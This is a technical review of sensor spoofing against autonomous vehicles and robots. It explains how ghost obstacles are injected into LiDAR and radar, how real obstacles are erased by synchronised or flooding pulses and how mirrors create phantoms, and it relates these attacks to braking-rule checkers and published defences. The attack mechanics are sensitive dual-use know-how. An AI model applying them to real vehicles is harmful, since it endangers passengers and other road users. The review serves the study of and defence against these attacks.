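# Sensor spoofing attacks that feed false state to autonomous machines

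## How sensor readings become the facts that safety rules are applied to

Sensor spoofing means sending a sensor a physical signal, such as light, radio waves or sound, that makes it report something false. Self-driving cars, drones, ships and robots are vulnerable because they act on a description of their surroundings that software builds from sensor readings. The central part of that description is the state estimate, the machine's current best numbers for its own position and motion and for the objects around it. The software also keeps a world model, the stored description of objects, places and map that the machine uses to plan.

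Many of these machines also have a rule checker, meaning any component that allows, blocks or changes an action by testing it against a rule. A simple rule for a car is to brake when an obstacle ahead is too close. To apply it, the checker needs a distance and a speed, which it takes from the state estimate.

### From the sensor to the motors

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped van. A laser sensor on the roof sends out pulses and detects their echoes. Perception software groups the echoes into one object, labels it a vehicle and gives it a position, a size and a speed. Localisation software works out where the car is, usually by combining satellite positioning, motion sensors and a detailed map. The results go into the state estimate. The planner uses this estimate to pick a path and a speed, and the rule checker uses it to test the plan. If the plan passes, a controller turns it into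 commands for the steering, motor and brakes.

Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, calls this the modular design and lists error propagation among its main weaknesses, because one misclassified traffic light can lead to a wrong path and then to a collision. Information is also lost between modules. An object detector typically passes on only a box and a label, so later modules work without the rest of the scene.

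Cars, ground robots and drones share this chain, according to *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Zhang, Luo and colleagues' 2025 survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences. They depend on each part of it to different degrees. A drone uses its motion sensors to stay level, with a control loop that may run 400 times a second. A car has to place itself in the correct lane, so it relies heavily on sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' readings into one estimate.

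*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) treats sensing as a function ŝ that turns raw sensor and map data x into a description of the road, and planning as a function π that turns a description into a driving command. If s is the true state of the road, the ideal command is π(s), but the car carries out π(ŝ(x)). The paper first assumes the description is accurate when it explains planning, and addresses sensing errors afterwards.

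The rule checker usually sits between the planner and the motors. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes a standard arrangement in which a complex controller drives most of the time, and a decision module switches to a simple controller when a safety condition is about to fail. A safety filter instead changes a command only as much as safety requires. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a checker used in the company's commercial robotaxis, where a learned model generates trajectories and a separate onboard layer verifies them. The company says its explicit representations of objects and roads make it possible to validate safety while the car drives.

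Some newer cars have no such explicit stage. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" neural networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, while Waymo holds that such networks on their own lack sufficient guardrails. An end-to-end car still depends on its sensors, but applying a distance rule to it requires getting a distance estimate from some source.

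### How each sensor measures

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sends out laser pulses and times their return. The distance to an object is the speed of light times the round-trip time, divided by two. An echo from 15 metres away arrives after about 100 nanoseconds, and an error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. A full scan produces a set of 3D points called a point cloud.

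Cameras record the light that objects reflect or give off, without emitting any signal themselves. Cars use them to read signs and traffic lights because they capture colour and texture at high resolution. The image is flat, however, so software has to infer distance from it.

Radar sends out radio waves and receives their echoes. The delay gives the distance, and the Doppler shift, a change in frequency caused by motion, gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. Radar works in the dark and in bad weather, but its spatial resolution is low, as *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) notes. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on the visual perception of self-driving systems, describes metal as a strong reflector of radar and wood as almost transparent to it.

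Satellites in a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS or Galileo, broadcast time-stamped radio signals from known orbits, and a receiver computes its position from their arrival times. The receiver has to solve for three coordinates and its own clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites.

Inertial sensors need no outside signal. Accelerometers measure acceleration and gyroscopes measure rotation, and software adds up these measurements over time to get speed, heading and position. Small errors also add up. A constant acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² puts the position off by 5 metres after ten seconds, so navigation software keeps correcting the inertial result with GNSS or other sensors.

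### Spoofing and the things that resemble it

Inside a sensor, a transducer turns the physical stimulus into a weak electrical signal, and circuits then amplify, filter and digitise it. Spoofing acts before digitisation, so the sensor still outputs a number in the usual format, and nothing in that number shows where the light, radio wave or sound came from.

An attacker can send a sensor the kind of signal it is built to receive, such as laser pulses fired at a LiDAR, or a signal it is not meant to receive. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the second kind "out-of-band" signals in *SoK*, a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware. Some have the right physical form but lie outside the intended range, such as ultrasound aimed at a microphone. Others have a different physical form. For example, sound can shake the tiny mechanical parts of a gyroscope at their natural frequency, so that it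 reports rotation that is not happening.

Jamming overwhelms a sensor's signal so that the sensor reports nothing useful. It attacks availability, whereas spoofing attacks integrity. A GNSS receiver that loses its satellite signals can usually flag the loss, so the machine can slow down or switch to other sensors. A spoofed receiver that computes a plausible false position may give no warning.

Altering a physical object is different from spoofing a sensor. A sticker on a stop sign can make a neural network classify the sign as something else, but the camera records the sticker accurately, and the mistake arises in the software that interprets the image. Researchers differ on whether to group the two together. Zhang and colleagues include stickers and specially shaped objects in their survey, while Xiao and colleagues leave them out because they exploit no weakness in the sensor. Projected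 images are an intermediate case because the camera records the light correctly, but the attacker supplies that light and can switch it off.

Breaking into the car's computer and editing the data is tampering, a problem for conventional computer security. Encryption and digital signatures can protect a reading on its way from the sensor to the planner, but they don't help if the reading was false before the sensor digitised it. A spoofer also doesn't need to touch the machine. The attacker model in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) excludes direct physical access.

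Fog, glare, dirt and worn parts also produce false readings, though no one intends them, and engineers plan for these faults with probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three independently built sensing systems that decide by majority whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose each system has a probability of at most p of missing a danger and at most p of reporting a false one. If the errors of any two systems are nearly independent, the probability that the majority makes either mistake is at most 6cp², where c measures how far the errors fall short of full independence. With c = 1 and p = 1 in 100,000, this limit is 6 in 10 billion. They argue for independence by citing natural causes of error, such as bad weather affecting a camera and irrelevant metal objects confusing a radar. An attacker chooses when to interfere and with which sensors, so the calculation does not apply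 to spoofing without a further argument.

### One braking rule, four falsehoods

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and a braking rate of 7 m/s², that is about 20 metres, ignoring reaction time. Suppose the safety rule is to brake when an obstacle ahead in the car's lane is nearer than the braking distance.

If a real, stationary obstacle comes into view late, 15 metres ahead, and the state estimate is true, the safety rules require the car to brake. The car cannot stop in time, but braking cuts its speed at impact to about 30 km/h. The table compares this case with four false estimates.

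| State estimate | Comparison | Verdict | What happens on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: obstacle at 15 m, car at 60 km/h | 15 m is less than 20 m | Brake | Impact at about 30 km/h |
| Ghost obstacle added at 8 m | 8 m is less than 20 m | Brake | Impact at about 30 km/h |
| Real obstacle missing | Nothing ahead | Drive on | Impact at 60 km/h, 0.9 seconds later |
| Car placed one lane over | Nothing ahead in the estimated lane | Drive on | Impact at 60 km/h, if the car holds its course |
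| Car's speed given as 30 km/h | 15 m is more than 5 m | Drive on until 5 m remain, then brake | Impact at about 52 km/h |

The checker computes the rule correctly in every row.

The ghost doesn't change the car's response here, because the real obstacle already requires braking. On an empty road, the same ghost would cause an emergency stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this kind of error a safety problem, not just a nuisance, because a car that brakes hard at high speed for no reason may have another car close behind it.

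The effect of the lane error depends on how the software stores the obstacle. If the world model has already fixed the obstacle at a point on the map, moving the car's estimated position sideways takes the obstacle out of the car's path. If the checker uses the obstacle's position relative to the car, as the LiDAR measures it, the obstacle stays straight ahead and the verdict is still to brake. A small error in lane position is enough to change the verdict. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car at 30 m/s has a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car must immediately slow at 3 m/s² or more if that vehicle is in its lane, but need not brake hard if the vehicle is at the roadside. The two positions are 5 metres apart, less than 3.5% of the distance to the vehicle.

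The false speed does its damage through the square in the formula: half the speed gives a quarter of the braking distance.

Real rules contain more terms, but they can fail in the same way. The best-known family is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. For one car following another in a single lane, as Hasuo sets it out, the gap between them must be greater than

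v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + a_max·ρ)² / (2·a_brake,min) − v_f² / (2·a_brake,max),

or greater than zero if this expression is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a_max is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time, a_brake,min is the rear car's comfortable braking rate and a_brake,max is the front car's emergency braking rate. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the rear car speeds up until it responds while the front car brakes as hard as it can. Hasuo proves that if the condition holds and the rear car then makes the prescribed response, the two do not collide.

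Hasuo quotes one published set of values, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and the three rates at 2, 4 and 8 m/s². With these, a car behind a stationary one needs a gap of about 42 metres at 60 km/h and about 13 metres at 30 km/h. A gap of 15 metres therefore fails the test at the true speed of 60 km/h but passes it at the false speed of 30 km/h. The theorem remains valid, but its starting condition does not hold on the road. Hasuo acknowledges that errors in measuring positions or recognising objects can make the values used in the rule wrong.

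### The argument in four premises

The example suggests a general argument about rule checkers:

1. The checker's verdict depends only on the state estimate. If the estimate is the same, the verdict is the same, whatever is on the road.
2. An outsider can falsify sensor readings.
3. False readings reach the state estimate.
4. The checker has no separate route to the truth.

If all four conditions hold, an outsider who finds the right false sensor reading can make a working checker approve an action that its rule forbids, or block one that its rule permits, without changing the rule or the software.

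A false reading changes the verdict only if it is false in the right way. If spoofing moved the obstacle in the example from 15 metres to 18, the verdict would still be to brake, because the false distance has to exceed 20 metres to change it. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes a related point about RSS. Under the model's assumptions, only sensing failures can lead to a safety incident, but a car that fails to detect an object 50 metres off the road still has all the information the rule requires.

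Some papers come close to claiming that a false sensor reading always produces a false estimate. According to *Sensor Security* (2022), transducers cannot distinguish genuine signals from malicious ones, and the controller "blindly trusts signals coming from sensors". Other researchers are more careful about this step. Zhang and colleagues stress that an attack can succeed against one component without harming the system, because the error has to survive fusion and every later module. Xiao and colleagues also note that a sensor can fail without the machine failing.

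Part of the question can be settled by proof for a given design. In *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021) model the machine with its sensors intact and under attack, and examine whether the attack can influence the safety property. The answer depends on which sensors the attacker can reach and what other information the checker can use. For example, a checker with its own distance sensor could compare that reading with the planner's state estimate, so the attacker would have to falsify both.

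## Ghost obstacles injected into LiDAR and radar data

A simple LiDAR cannot check that an echo came from its own laser pulse. An attacker who sends a similar pulse at the right moment can therefore add a false point to the point cloud. With enough false points in the right arrangement, the car's software reports an obstacle on an empty road, and the car may brake for it. Researchers call this an injection attack and the false obstacle a ghost or phantom.

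### Why a LiDAR accepts a foreign pulse

*Illusion and Dazzle* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the timing of a scanning LiDAR. After each pulse, the sensor accepts light for a fixed receiving time, accepts none for a short dead time, and then fires again. It treats any pulse that arrives during the receiving time as an echo of the pulse it just sent. A LiDAR with a range of 100 metres needs a receiving time of about 667 nanoseconds. A foreign pulse that arrives 67 nanoseconds after firing produces a point 10 metres away.

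The attacker controls only a false point's distance. The LiDAR assigns each point the direction in which it fired, so a false point always lies along a line that the sensor was measuring. The receiver also detects the attacker's light only while facing the attacker. Shin and colleagues calculate that the Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating LiDAR with 16 lasers, in principle needs a receiving angle of only 0.0048 degrees. They found that real receivers accept light from much wider angles, which allows one spoofer to create false points in a range of directions.

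### From relaying a pulse to predicting it

*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, 2015) describes laboratory attacks on the ibeo LUX 3, a LiDAR for cars, using hardware that cost less than 60 dollars. The researchers received the sensor's pulses and sent them back after a delay, which produced a wall of false points. Repeating the signal produced several copies of the wall. This method, known as relaying, requires no knowledge of how the LiDAR schedules its pulses.

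Relaying, however, cannot place a ghost closer than the spoofer. If the spoofer is at distance s and the ghost is to appear at distance l, the added delay must be 2(l − s)/c, where c is the speed of light. From 20 metres away, a delay of 67 nanoseconds puts the ghost at 30 metres. A ghost at 10 metres would need a negative delay, so the attacker would have to answer the pulse before receiving it. The ghost also appears in the same direction as the spoofer, so the attacker stands in front of it and, as Shin and colleagues point out, is the more threatening obstacle to the car.

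Shin and colleagues got round this limit by using the regularity of the pulses. For the ghost at 10 metres, with the spoofer still at 20, the false echo has to reach the LiDAR 67 nanoseconds after a pulse leaves. Light takes the same time to travel from the spoofer to the LiDAR, so the attacker has to fire at the same instant as the LiDAR, well before the pulse reaches the spoofer. The attacker can do this only by predicting the pulse from earlier ones. Shin and colleagues demonstrated this technique, called synchronised spoofing, on the VLP-16. They found no LiDAR for self-driving whose specification mentioned a random pulse pattern.

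### How a few dozen points became a car

Shin and colleagues could place about ten false points. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) raised the number to about 60, and *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) raised it to about 200. These figures come from a later review, which in one place gives only about 20 for the 2019 work. A real car close ahead returns roughly 2,000 points, far more than any of these attacks produced.

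The small ghosts worked because the object detector, the neural network that groups points into cars, cyclists and pedestrians, has to recognise cars from only a few points when they are distant or partly hidden. Cao and colleagues used knowledge of the network's internals to search for a small arrangement of points that it would label as a vehicle. Sun and colleagues did not need that knowledge. They used the kind of sparse pattern that a distant or hidden car produces and placed it directly in front of the victim.

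Sun and colleagues also proposed a defence, CARLO, based on occlusion. A solid car blocks the laser, so the LiDAR should record little behind it. If the sensor still measures the road through a supposed car 8 metres ahead, the car is probably not there. The defence assumes that the ghost has few points, which was safe when spoofers could inject only 200.

Both attacks also assumed that the attacker could place each point exactly at its computed position. No one had measured how accurately a spoofer could do this, or tested whether it could do it at all on a LiDAR other than the VLP-16.

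### Nine LiDARs instead of one

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues examined nine LiDARs from seven manufacturers. Three were first-generation models from 2016 and 2017, and six were newer designs with more of their electronics on a single chip.

With better optics and timing, they far exceeded earlier results on the VLP-16, injecting more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees of the horizontal view. The number fell only slightly when they moved the spoofer from 2 to 10 metres away. They drew letters, a person and a car in the point cloud. Individual points had a typical error of about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. An attacker with this much control does not need to exploit a weakness in the detector, because the ghost can have as many points as a real car. The ghost can also hide what lies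 behind it, so defences such as CARLO may fail.

None of the other LiDARs allowed the same control. Sato and colleagues reported injection measurements for seven of the nine:

| LiDAR | Relevant feature | False points injected | Freely chosen shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | One laser at a time, regular timing | 6,523 | Yes |
| VLP-32c | Two lasers at a time, regular timing | 9,711 | No |
| OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 | No |
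| Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | No |
| Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | No |
| L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 | No |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | No |

The VLP-32c is an older model without either protection, but the attacker's beam is too wide to spoof one of its two lasers without also spoofing the other, so false points appear in pairs at equal distances. The Horizon registered the most false points, but at random distances, so they erased the outline of the laboratory without forming any object the researchers had chosen. The figure for the OS1-32 is low partly because the sensor uses an uncommon laser wavelength, and the researchers could not buy a strong enough source to match it.

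### What timing randomisation does to a ghost

Five of the six newer models vary the interval between pulses. Manufacturers added this to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, but it also removes the regular timing that synchronised spoofing depends on. If the attacker's guess at the firing time is off by 10 nanoseconds, the false point moves 1.5 metres along the beam. Each point gets a different error, so a car-shaped pattern smears along the line of sight.

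Plain relaying still works against LiDARs that randomise their pulse timing, because the relay is triggered by the real pulse. Sato and colleagues relayed the light of one such model, the Leddar Pixell, and moved a whole row of its points far into the distance. But the method could not have placed an object between the spoofer and the sensor.

Researchers simulated the timing errors they had measured to find out whether a smeared ghost still fools a detector. They placed a ghost car at 15 distances between 0 and 14 metres and ran five detectors on the results. The detectors covered the three main designs, which group points into small blocks, process the points directly, or do both. Without randomisation, the detectors reported the ghost in 80% to 100% of cases. With randomisation, their averages ranged from 16% to 34%.

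The training data mattered even more than the design. Sato and colleagues compared five versions of one detector, PointPillars, each trained on a different driving dataset. Averaged over the randomised sensors, the ghost succeeded in 10% of cases against the version from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, 16% against the version trained on Waymo data, 90% against the Lyft version and 100% against the nuScenes version. The last two report a car from as few as ten points, so even a badly smeared ghost is enough.

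The success rates come from a lenient test, in which any overlap between the reported object and the intended position counted as a success. Larger timing variations also didn't always give better protection. For PointPillars trained on the KITTI dataset, the ghost succeeded in 2% of cases with the Helios's small variations and in 60% with the Pixell's much larger ones. These figures only partly support Sato and colleagues' recommendation to make the variation as large as possible.

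### Why a fingerprint helps less than it should

Pulse fingerprinting marks a LiDAR's pulses so that the sensor can identify their echoes. The Hesai XT32 sends its pulses in pairs. Hesai does not document the mechanism, but Sato and colleagues infer that the sensor accepts an echo only when the gap between the two pulses is correct. Randomly fired pulses from another source sometimes match that gap by chance, which explains the 113 false points.

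That is less than 2% of the number on the VLP-16, but it may still be enough. When the researchers thinned a ghost car to 100 randomly chosen points, its success rate dropped by only 3% on average. Detectors were substantially protected only when about ten points remained, and some still reported the car. The simulation left out the spoofer's aiming errors, so it probably overstates how well such a ghost would work in practice.

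A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but it would shorten the LiDAR's range. Eye-safety rules limit the total laser power, so a LiDAR that sends N pulses per measurement can give each pulse only 1/N of that power. The range then falls by a factor of roughly √N, so a four-pulse fingerprint would halve it. Timing randomisation does not reduce the range, which is the main reason Sato and colleagues recommend it.

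### How one old sensor came to stand for all LiDAR

After 2017 the VLP-16 became the usual target for spoofing research. Later papers either tested on it or cited earlier VLP-16 results as proof that an attacker could place 200 points at will. But the VLP-16 fires one laser at a time on a fixed schedule and has neither of the two protections. Attackers could place points freely only because of those features, yet the literature treated this as possible against LiDAR in general.

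Researchers overestimated what spoofers could do to newer sensors. They also underestimated what spoofers could do to the VLP-16, because they assumed a limit of 200 points.

In their study of nine LiDARs, Sato and colleagues could not test Waymo's in-house LiDARs, which are not for sale, or models that use a longer infrared wavelength. They tested only stationary sensors. The study's reassuring result applies only to injection attacks. Attacks that remove real objects do not need to create a chosen shape, and they also worked on most of the newer models.

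### Why better detectors report more ghosts

The five detectors in that study date from 2018 to 2020. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors, most of them newer, on simulated attacks. They cut the points belonging to real cars out of recordings in Waymo's public dataset and inserted them into other scenes, 15 to 20 metres ahead of the recording car. They also deleted the points that a solid car in that position would have hidden. Each ghost had 100 to 1,000 points and lasted about three seconds.

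The detectors reported the ghost in 7% to 54% of cases, depending on the detector and the setting. A detection counted only if the reported box overlapped the ghost's true outline by at least 70%. This scoring was much stricter than in the nine-LiDAR study, so the figures are not comparable. For most detectors, at least a fifth of the ghost detections had a confidence above 0.7, so discarding low-confidence objects would leave many ghosts in place.

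Surprisingly, detectors that do better on clean driving data tended to report more ghosts. In the hardest setting, with a dense ghost fixed at one spot on the road, CenterPoint had the lowest ghost rate at 32%, although it was the weakest of the nine detectors on clean data. MSF-8f, one of the strongest on clean data, had the highest at 54%.

Zhang, Panse and colleagues trace this vulnerability to a common training method. To give a detector more examples, developers copy cars from one recorded scene and paste them into others, often where they don't physically fit the surrounding points. A detector trained this way learns to accept inserted cars like those a spoofer supplies. An alternative explanation is that strong detectors combine several scans, so a false object stays in memory and has more influence on what they detect.

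To separate the two explanations, the researchers added a memory stage at the start of a detector that did not combine past detections. The detector became more resistant to removal attacks, but ghost attacks succeeded more often in five of six settings, by up to about 6 percentage points. Because the memory stage screens the scan before detection, the researchers doubt that accumulated errors alone explain the rise, and they take the result as support for the training explanation. This support is indirect because the experiment changed the memory and not the training data.

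ATLAS also assumes an attacker who can reproduce a recorded car at a chosen place, which Sato and colleagues achieved on only one of the LiDARs they tested. Its percentages measure how detectors respond to a well-made ghost, not how often a spoofer would succeed against a modern sensor on the road.

### Distant ghosts that cause hard braking

A ghost obstacle is harder to create close to the sensor than far away. The number of laser beams that strike a car falls with the square of its distance, so a car at 10 metres returns about four times as many points as the same car at 20. A convincing close ghost therefore needs many accurately placed points spread over a wide angle. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues judge that ghosts nearer than about 5 metres remain difficult to produce against modern sensors and robust detectors.

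Whether this protects a car depends on its speed. Under the simple braking rule, a car at 60 km/h has to brake for anything within 20 metres, so a ghost at 15 metres is close enough to stop it. At 30 km/h the braking distance is only 5 metres, so the ghost has to appear within the range where it is hardest to create. The ghost does not have to look like a car. According to Zhang, Panse and colleagues, later work by Sato's group, which also spoofed LiDAR on cars driving at 60 km/h, showed that 1,000 points arranged as a wall were enough to trigger emergency braking.

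An attacker may also be able to exploit the car's predictions of where other vehicles will go. Tracking software links detected objects across successive scans and fills in short gaps. Prediction software then extends each track into the future, and the planner avoids places where another vehicle is likely to be. Zhang and colleagues argue that a moving ghost at medium range can therefore cause hard braking without ever appearing close to the car.

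Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s when a ghost obstacle appears 25 metres ahead in the next lane. The ghost has no forward speed but moves sideways towards the car's lane at 1.8 m/s. The car would reach the ghost in about 1.7 seconds, by which time the ghost would have moved 3 metres into the car's path. To stop within those 25 metres, the car has to brake at 4.5 m/s² immediately, although its lane is still clear.

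The braking scenario requires a ghost that stays steady over many scans. At ten scans a second, the 35-centimetre shifts that Sato and colleagues measured would look like a speed of 3.5 m/s that keeps changing. A tracker might smooth out these shifts or drop the object. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one. They also note that Apollo smooths tracks before predicting motion and may make no prediction for a slow object. They derived the scenario by analysing how errors pass between modules and did not test it on a car.

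### Phantoms made with mirrors

An attacker can create a phantom without any electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors costing about 60 dollars. A LiDAR pulse hits the mirror, bounces to a nearby surface, such as a wall or the side of the car itself, and returns by the same path. The LiDAR treats the path as straight, so it records a point behind the mirror, at a distance equal to the length of the path from LiDAR to mirror to surface.

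The attacker sends no signal, so strictly speaking this is not sensor spoofing. The LiDAR correctly measures how far the light travels, and the error comes from assuming that it travels in a straight line. Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting do not protect against this, because the returning light is the sensor's own and arrives with the right timing. The test car carried an Ouster OS1-128, a relative of the OS1-32 on which Sato's laser produced only 28 false points.

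The car ran Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. With two mirror tiles, the software reported an unknown object. With four, it classified the object as a car with 65% confidence, and with six, 74%. When Autoware drove the car at 8 km/h through a turn towards the six mirrors, it stopped the car for the phantom. The angle of the mirrors determined whether the phantom appeared well before the turn or only a few metres away, where it caused a sudden stop.

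Yahia and colleagues simulated the effect on traffic with a second car following the first. The lead car braked from more than 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the follower ran into it. Phantoms of about 200, 55 and 25 points all led to a collision. The simulated car used the simulator's standard driving program instead of Autoware, so the collisions show what phantom braking could cause, not how Autoware would behave in traffic.

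Mirrors share the main weakness of relaying: the phantom always appears behind the mirror and in the same direction. The attacker also has to put up the mirror in advance, where the geometry works. The real-world tests took place at low speed in a car park and on an adjoining road. A thermal camera can help expose the trick because a phantom gives off no heat, but real objects stand out less from the road in hot weather.

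### Radar ghosts

Radar can be spoofed in a similar way with radio waves. A typical car radar sends out sweeps of changing frequency and calculates distance from the difference in frequency between the outgoing sweep and its echo. A spoofer has to copy the sweep closely enough for the radar to process it as an echo, and can then shift its timing to set a false distance. In the attacks that Zhang and colleagues survey, researchers created false objects, made real ones appear to move and falsified the apparent direction of echoes. Some did so without knowing the radar's settings in advance, by observing earlier sweeps and predicting the next ones. Spoofing is limited because the signal weakens with distance, a false direction requires precise control, and a moving ghost needs an unbroken series of false echoes. Radars can also vary their sweeps at random to make the next one harder to predict,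 much as LiDAR can randomise its timing. Ordinary cars are at risk as well as self-driving ones, because their automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings also rely on radar.

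## Real obstacles erased from LiDAR data

A removal attack makes a real object disappear from the point cloud. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) describes hiding real objects as more dangerous than injecting ghost objects because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision. A ghost object makes a car brake, but a car that misses a real obstacle keeps driving. In the braking example, this doubled the speed at impact.

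Removal is also harder because the obstacle has to stay hidden until the car can no longer stop, whereas a ghost may cause hard braking even if it appears in only a few scans. At 60 km/h and ten scans a second, a car moves 1.7 metres between scans. To hide a pedestrian while the car approaches from 70 metres to 20, the attacker has to succeed in about 30 scans in a row and keep the laser aimed at the moving sensor throughout. One failed scan may not matter, since tracking software usually needs more than one detection to confirm a new object. But the same software can keep tracking a known object through a short gap in detections, so the attack has to start early.

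### False echoes that the filter deletes

One way to remove an object relies on two features of LiDAR. A single laser pulse can produce several echoes, for example from a window and the wall behind it, and the rotating LiDARs used on cars normally keep only the strongest. Software then discards points very close to the sensor, usually within about a metre, because they tend to come from rain or the car's own roof.

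In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) sent the LiDAR strong false echoes timed to look as if they came from inside the discarded zone. The LiDAR kept each false echo instead of the weaker true one, and the filter then deleted the false echo, leaving no point in that direction.

Up to three filters discard points too close to the sensor: one in the sensor itself, one in the driver software that connects it to the computer, and one in the self-driving software. The widest of them sets the range in which the attacker can place false echoes. Developers could set the software filters to zero, but they usually cannot change the one inside the sensor. The attack also worked in all three of the VLP-16's recording modes, including the one that records two echoes per pulse. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the strength of their false echoes.

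The method requires synchronised spoofing because the false points must appear closer to the LiDAR than the attacker is. The points do not need to form a shape, since any distance inside the discarded zone works. Timing randomisation still defeats the method, because even a small timing error can put a false point outside the narrow zone.

### Hardware tests and simulated traffic

Cao and colleagues ran all their physical tests on the VLP-16. Indoors, from 2.5 metres away, they could clear a sector 45 degrees wide. The attack's reach shrank with distance and in daylight, and they tested it outdoors only up to 10 metres. In one test, a pedestrian crossed 4 metres in front of a stationary vehicle, and all the pedestrian's points disappeared while the pedestrian was inside the attacked sector.

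In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers drove a car at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone, starting 5 metres away, while a camera-guided spoofer beside the cone tracked the car's LiDAR. The attack had a success rate of 92.7% when success meant removing at least 90% of the cone's points, and 83.6% when it meant removing all of them. The researchers blame imprecise aiming for the failures.

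To test object detectors, the researchers simulated the attack by deleting points from KITTI recordings. They chose 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles, 6 to 28 metres away, that the software normally detected with high confidence. Apollo's detector and PointPillars stopped detecting the pedestrians once the attack covered an angle of 2 to 3 degrees, well before all the points were gone. Hiding a vehicle took 15 degrees with Apollo and 6 with PointPillars. Autoware groups nearby points into clusters, and removing a whole cluster took 8 degrees for a pedestrian and 23 for a vehicle.

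The researchers used the same recordings to test three fusion models, which combine LiDAR data with camera images. The attack did not change the images. The table shows how often each model detected the objects before the attack and when the attack covered them completely.

| Fusion model | Pedestrians, no attack | Pedestrians, attack | Vehicles, no attack | Vehicles, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
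| Frustum-ConvNet | 73% | 4% | 72% | 6% |
| AVOD | 80% | 3% | 82% | 8% |
| Autoware fusion | 63% | 0% | 44% | 0% |

Autoware's result follows from its design, which combines a camera detection with a LiDAR detection only if the two overlap by at least half. Here there was no LiDAR detection. The other two figures depend partly on how strictly the researchers judged the position of the reported box. Frustum-ConvNet still found 29% of the vehicles on average across a range of stricter and looser criteria.

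The collisions in the paper all took place in LGSVL, a driving simulator, with Apollo controlling the car. The simulated attack removed every point in its sector, which the real attack did not always do. Without the attack, the car sped up to 32 km/h, then slowed and stopped more than 10 metres before the pedestrian or parked car. With the obstacle hidden, it kept its speed. Some runs ended in a collision even though the obstacle was inside the attacked sector for only 40% of the drive, because the obstacle reappeared when the car was too close to stop.

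CARLO, the occlusion check used to detect fake objects, made it slightly easier to hide real ones. It treats a car with too few points as a probable fake, and a real car that has lost most of its points looks much the same. With CARLO running, the attacker needed to cover an angle of 2.7 degrees instead of 3.3 to hide a pedestrian.

Cao and colleagues also tested two defences of their own. One looks for false shadows in the point cloud, and the other checks the horizontal directions of the points. The second detected every attack in their tests and raised a false alarm in 0.02% of normal cases.

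### A flood of pulses that scatters the points

High-frequency removal requires no prediction because the attacker fires pulses much faster than the LiDAR does, so at least one arrives during most of the LiDAR's receiving times. These pulses are stronger than the true echo, so the LiDAR records one of them instead and calculates a distance from its arrival time. The obstacle's points end up at random distances along their beams and no longer form a recognizable shape. Sato's group introduced the method in its study of nine LiDARs, where the method hid five cars from Apollo's detector.

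Timing randomisation doesn't stop an attacker from flooding the sensor with pulses, because the attacker doesn't need to know when the LiDAR fires. Any strong pulse that arrives while the sensor is receiving will work, even if the receiving window starts a little early or late. The resulting points may be too scattered to form a fake object, but they are enough to break up a real one.

The result resembles jamming, since the LiDAR provides no useful data in the attacked directions. But the sensor still outputs points in the usual format, so software that doesn't check for noise finds no object there and may treat the road as clear.

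Pulse fingerprinting was a stronger defense, because a flood matches the required gap between two pulses only by chance. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability of a match in the ideal case as min(1, t/T), where t is the error the LiDAR tolerates in the gap and T is the time between the attacker's pulses. Firing faster raises this probability, but it also overheats the laser and weakens its pulses until the true echo is stronger. On two Hesai LiDAR models with fingerprinting, the ordinary flood removed at most about 20% of the points.

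The researchers' adaptive version fires at the higher rate only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden, and lets the laser cool for the rest of the rotation. The attacker needs to know roughly where the LiDAR is facing, but not when it will send each pulse. In stationary tests over a 20-degree sector, the attack removed all the points on the Hesai AT128 and 96% on the XT32. Outdoors, it hid a car 12 metres from the XT32 with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds. The XT32 had registered very few false points in the earlier injection tests, so its fingerprint protected it much better against injection than against removal.

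A wider sector leaves the laser less time to cool. With a 60-degree sector, the removal rate fell to 38% on the XT32 but stayed at 90% on the AT128.

### A car at 60 km/h

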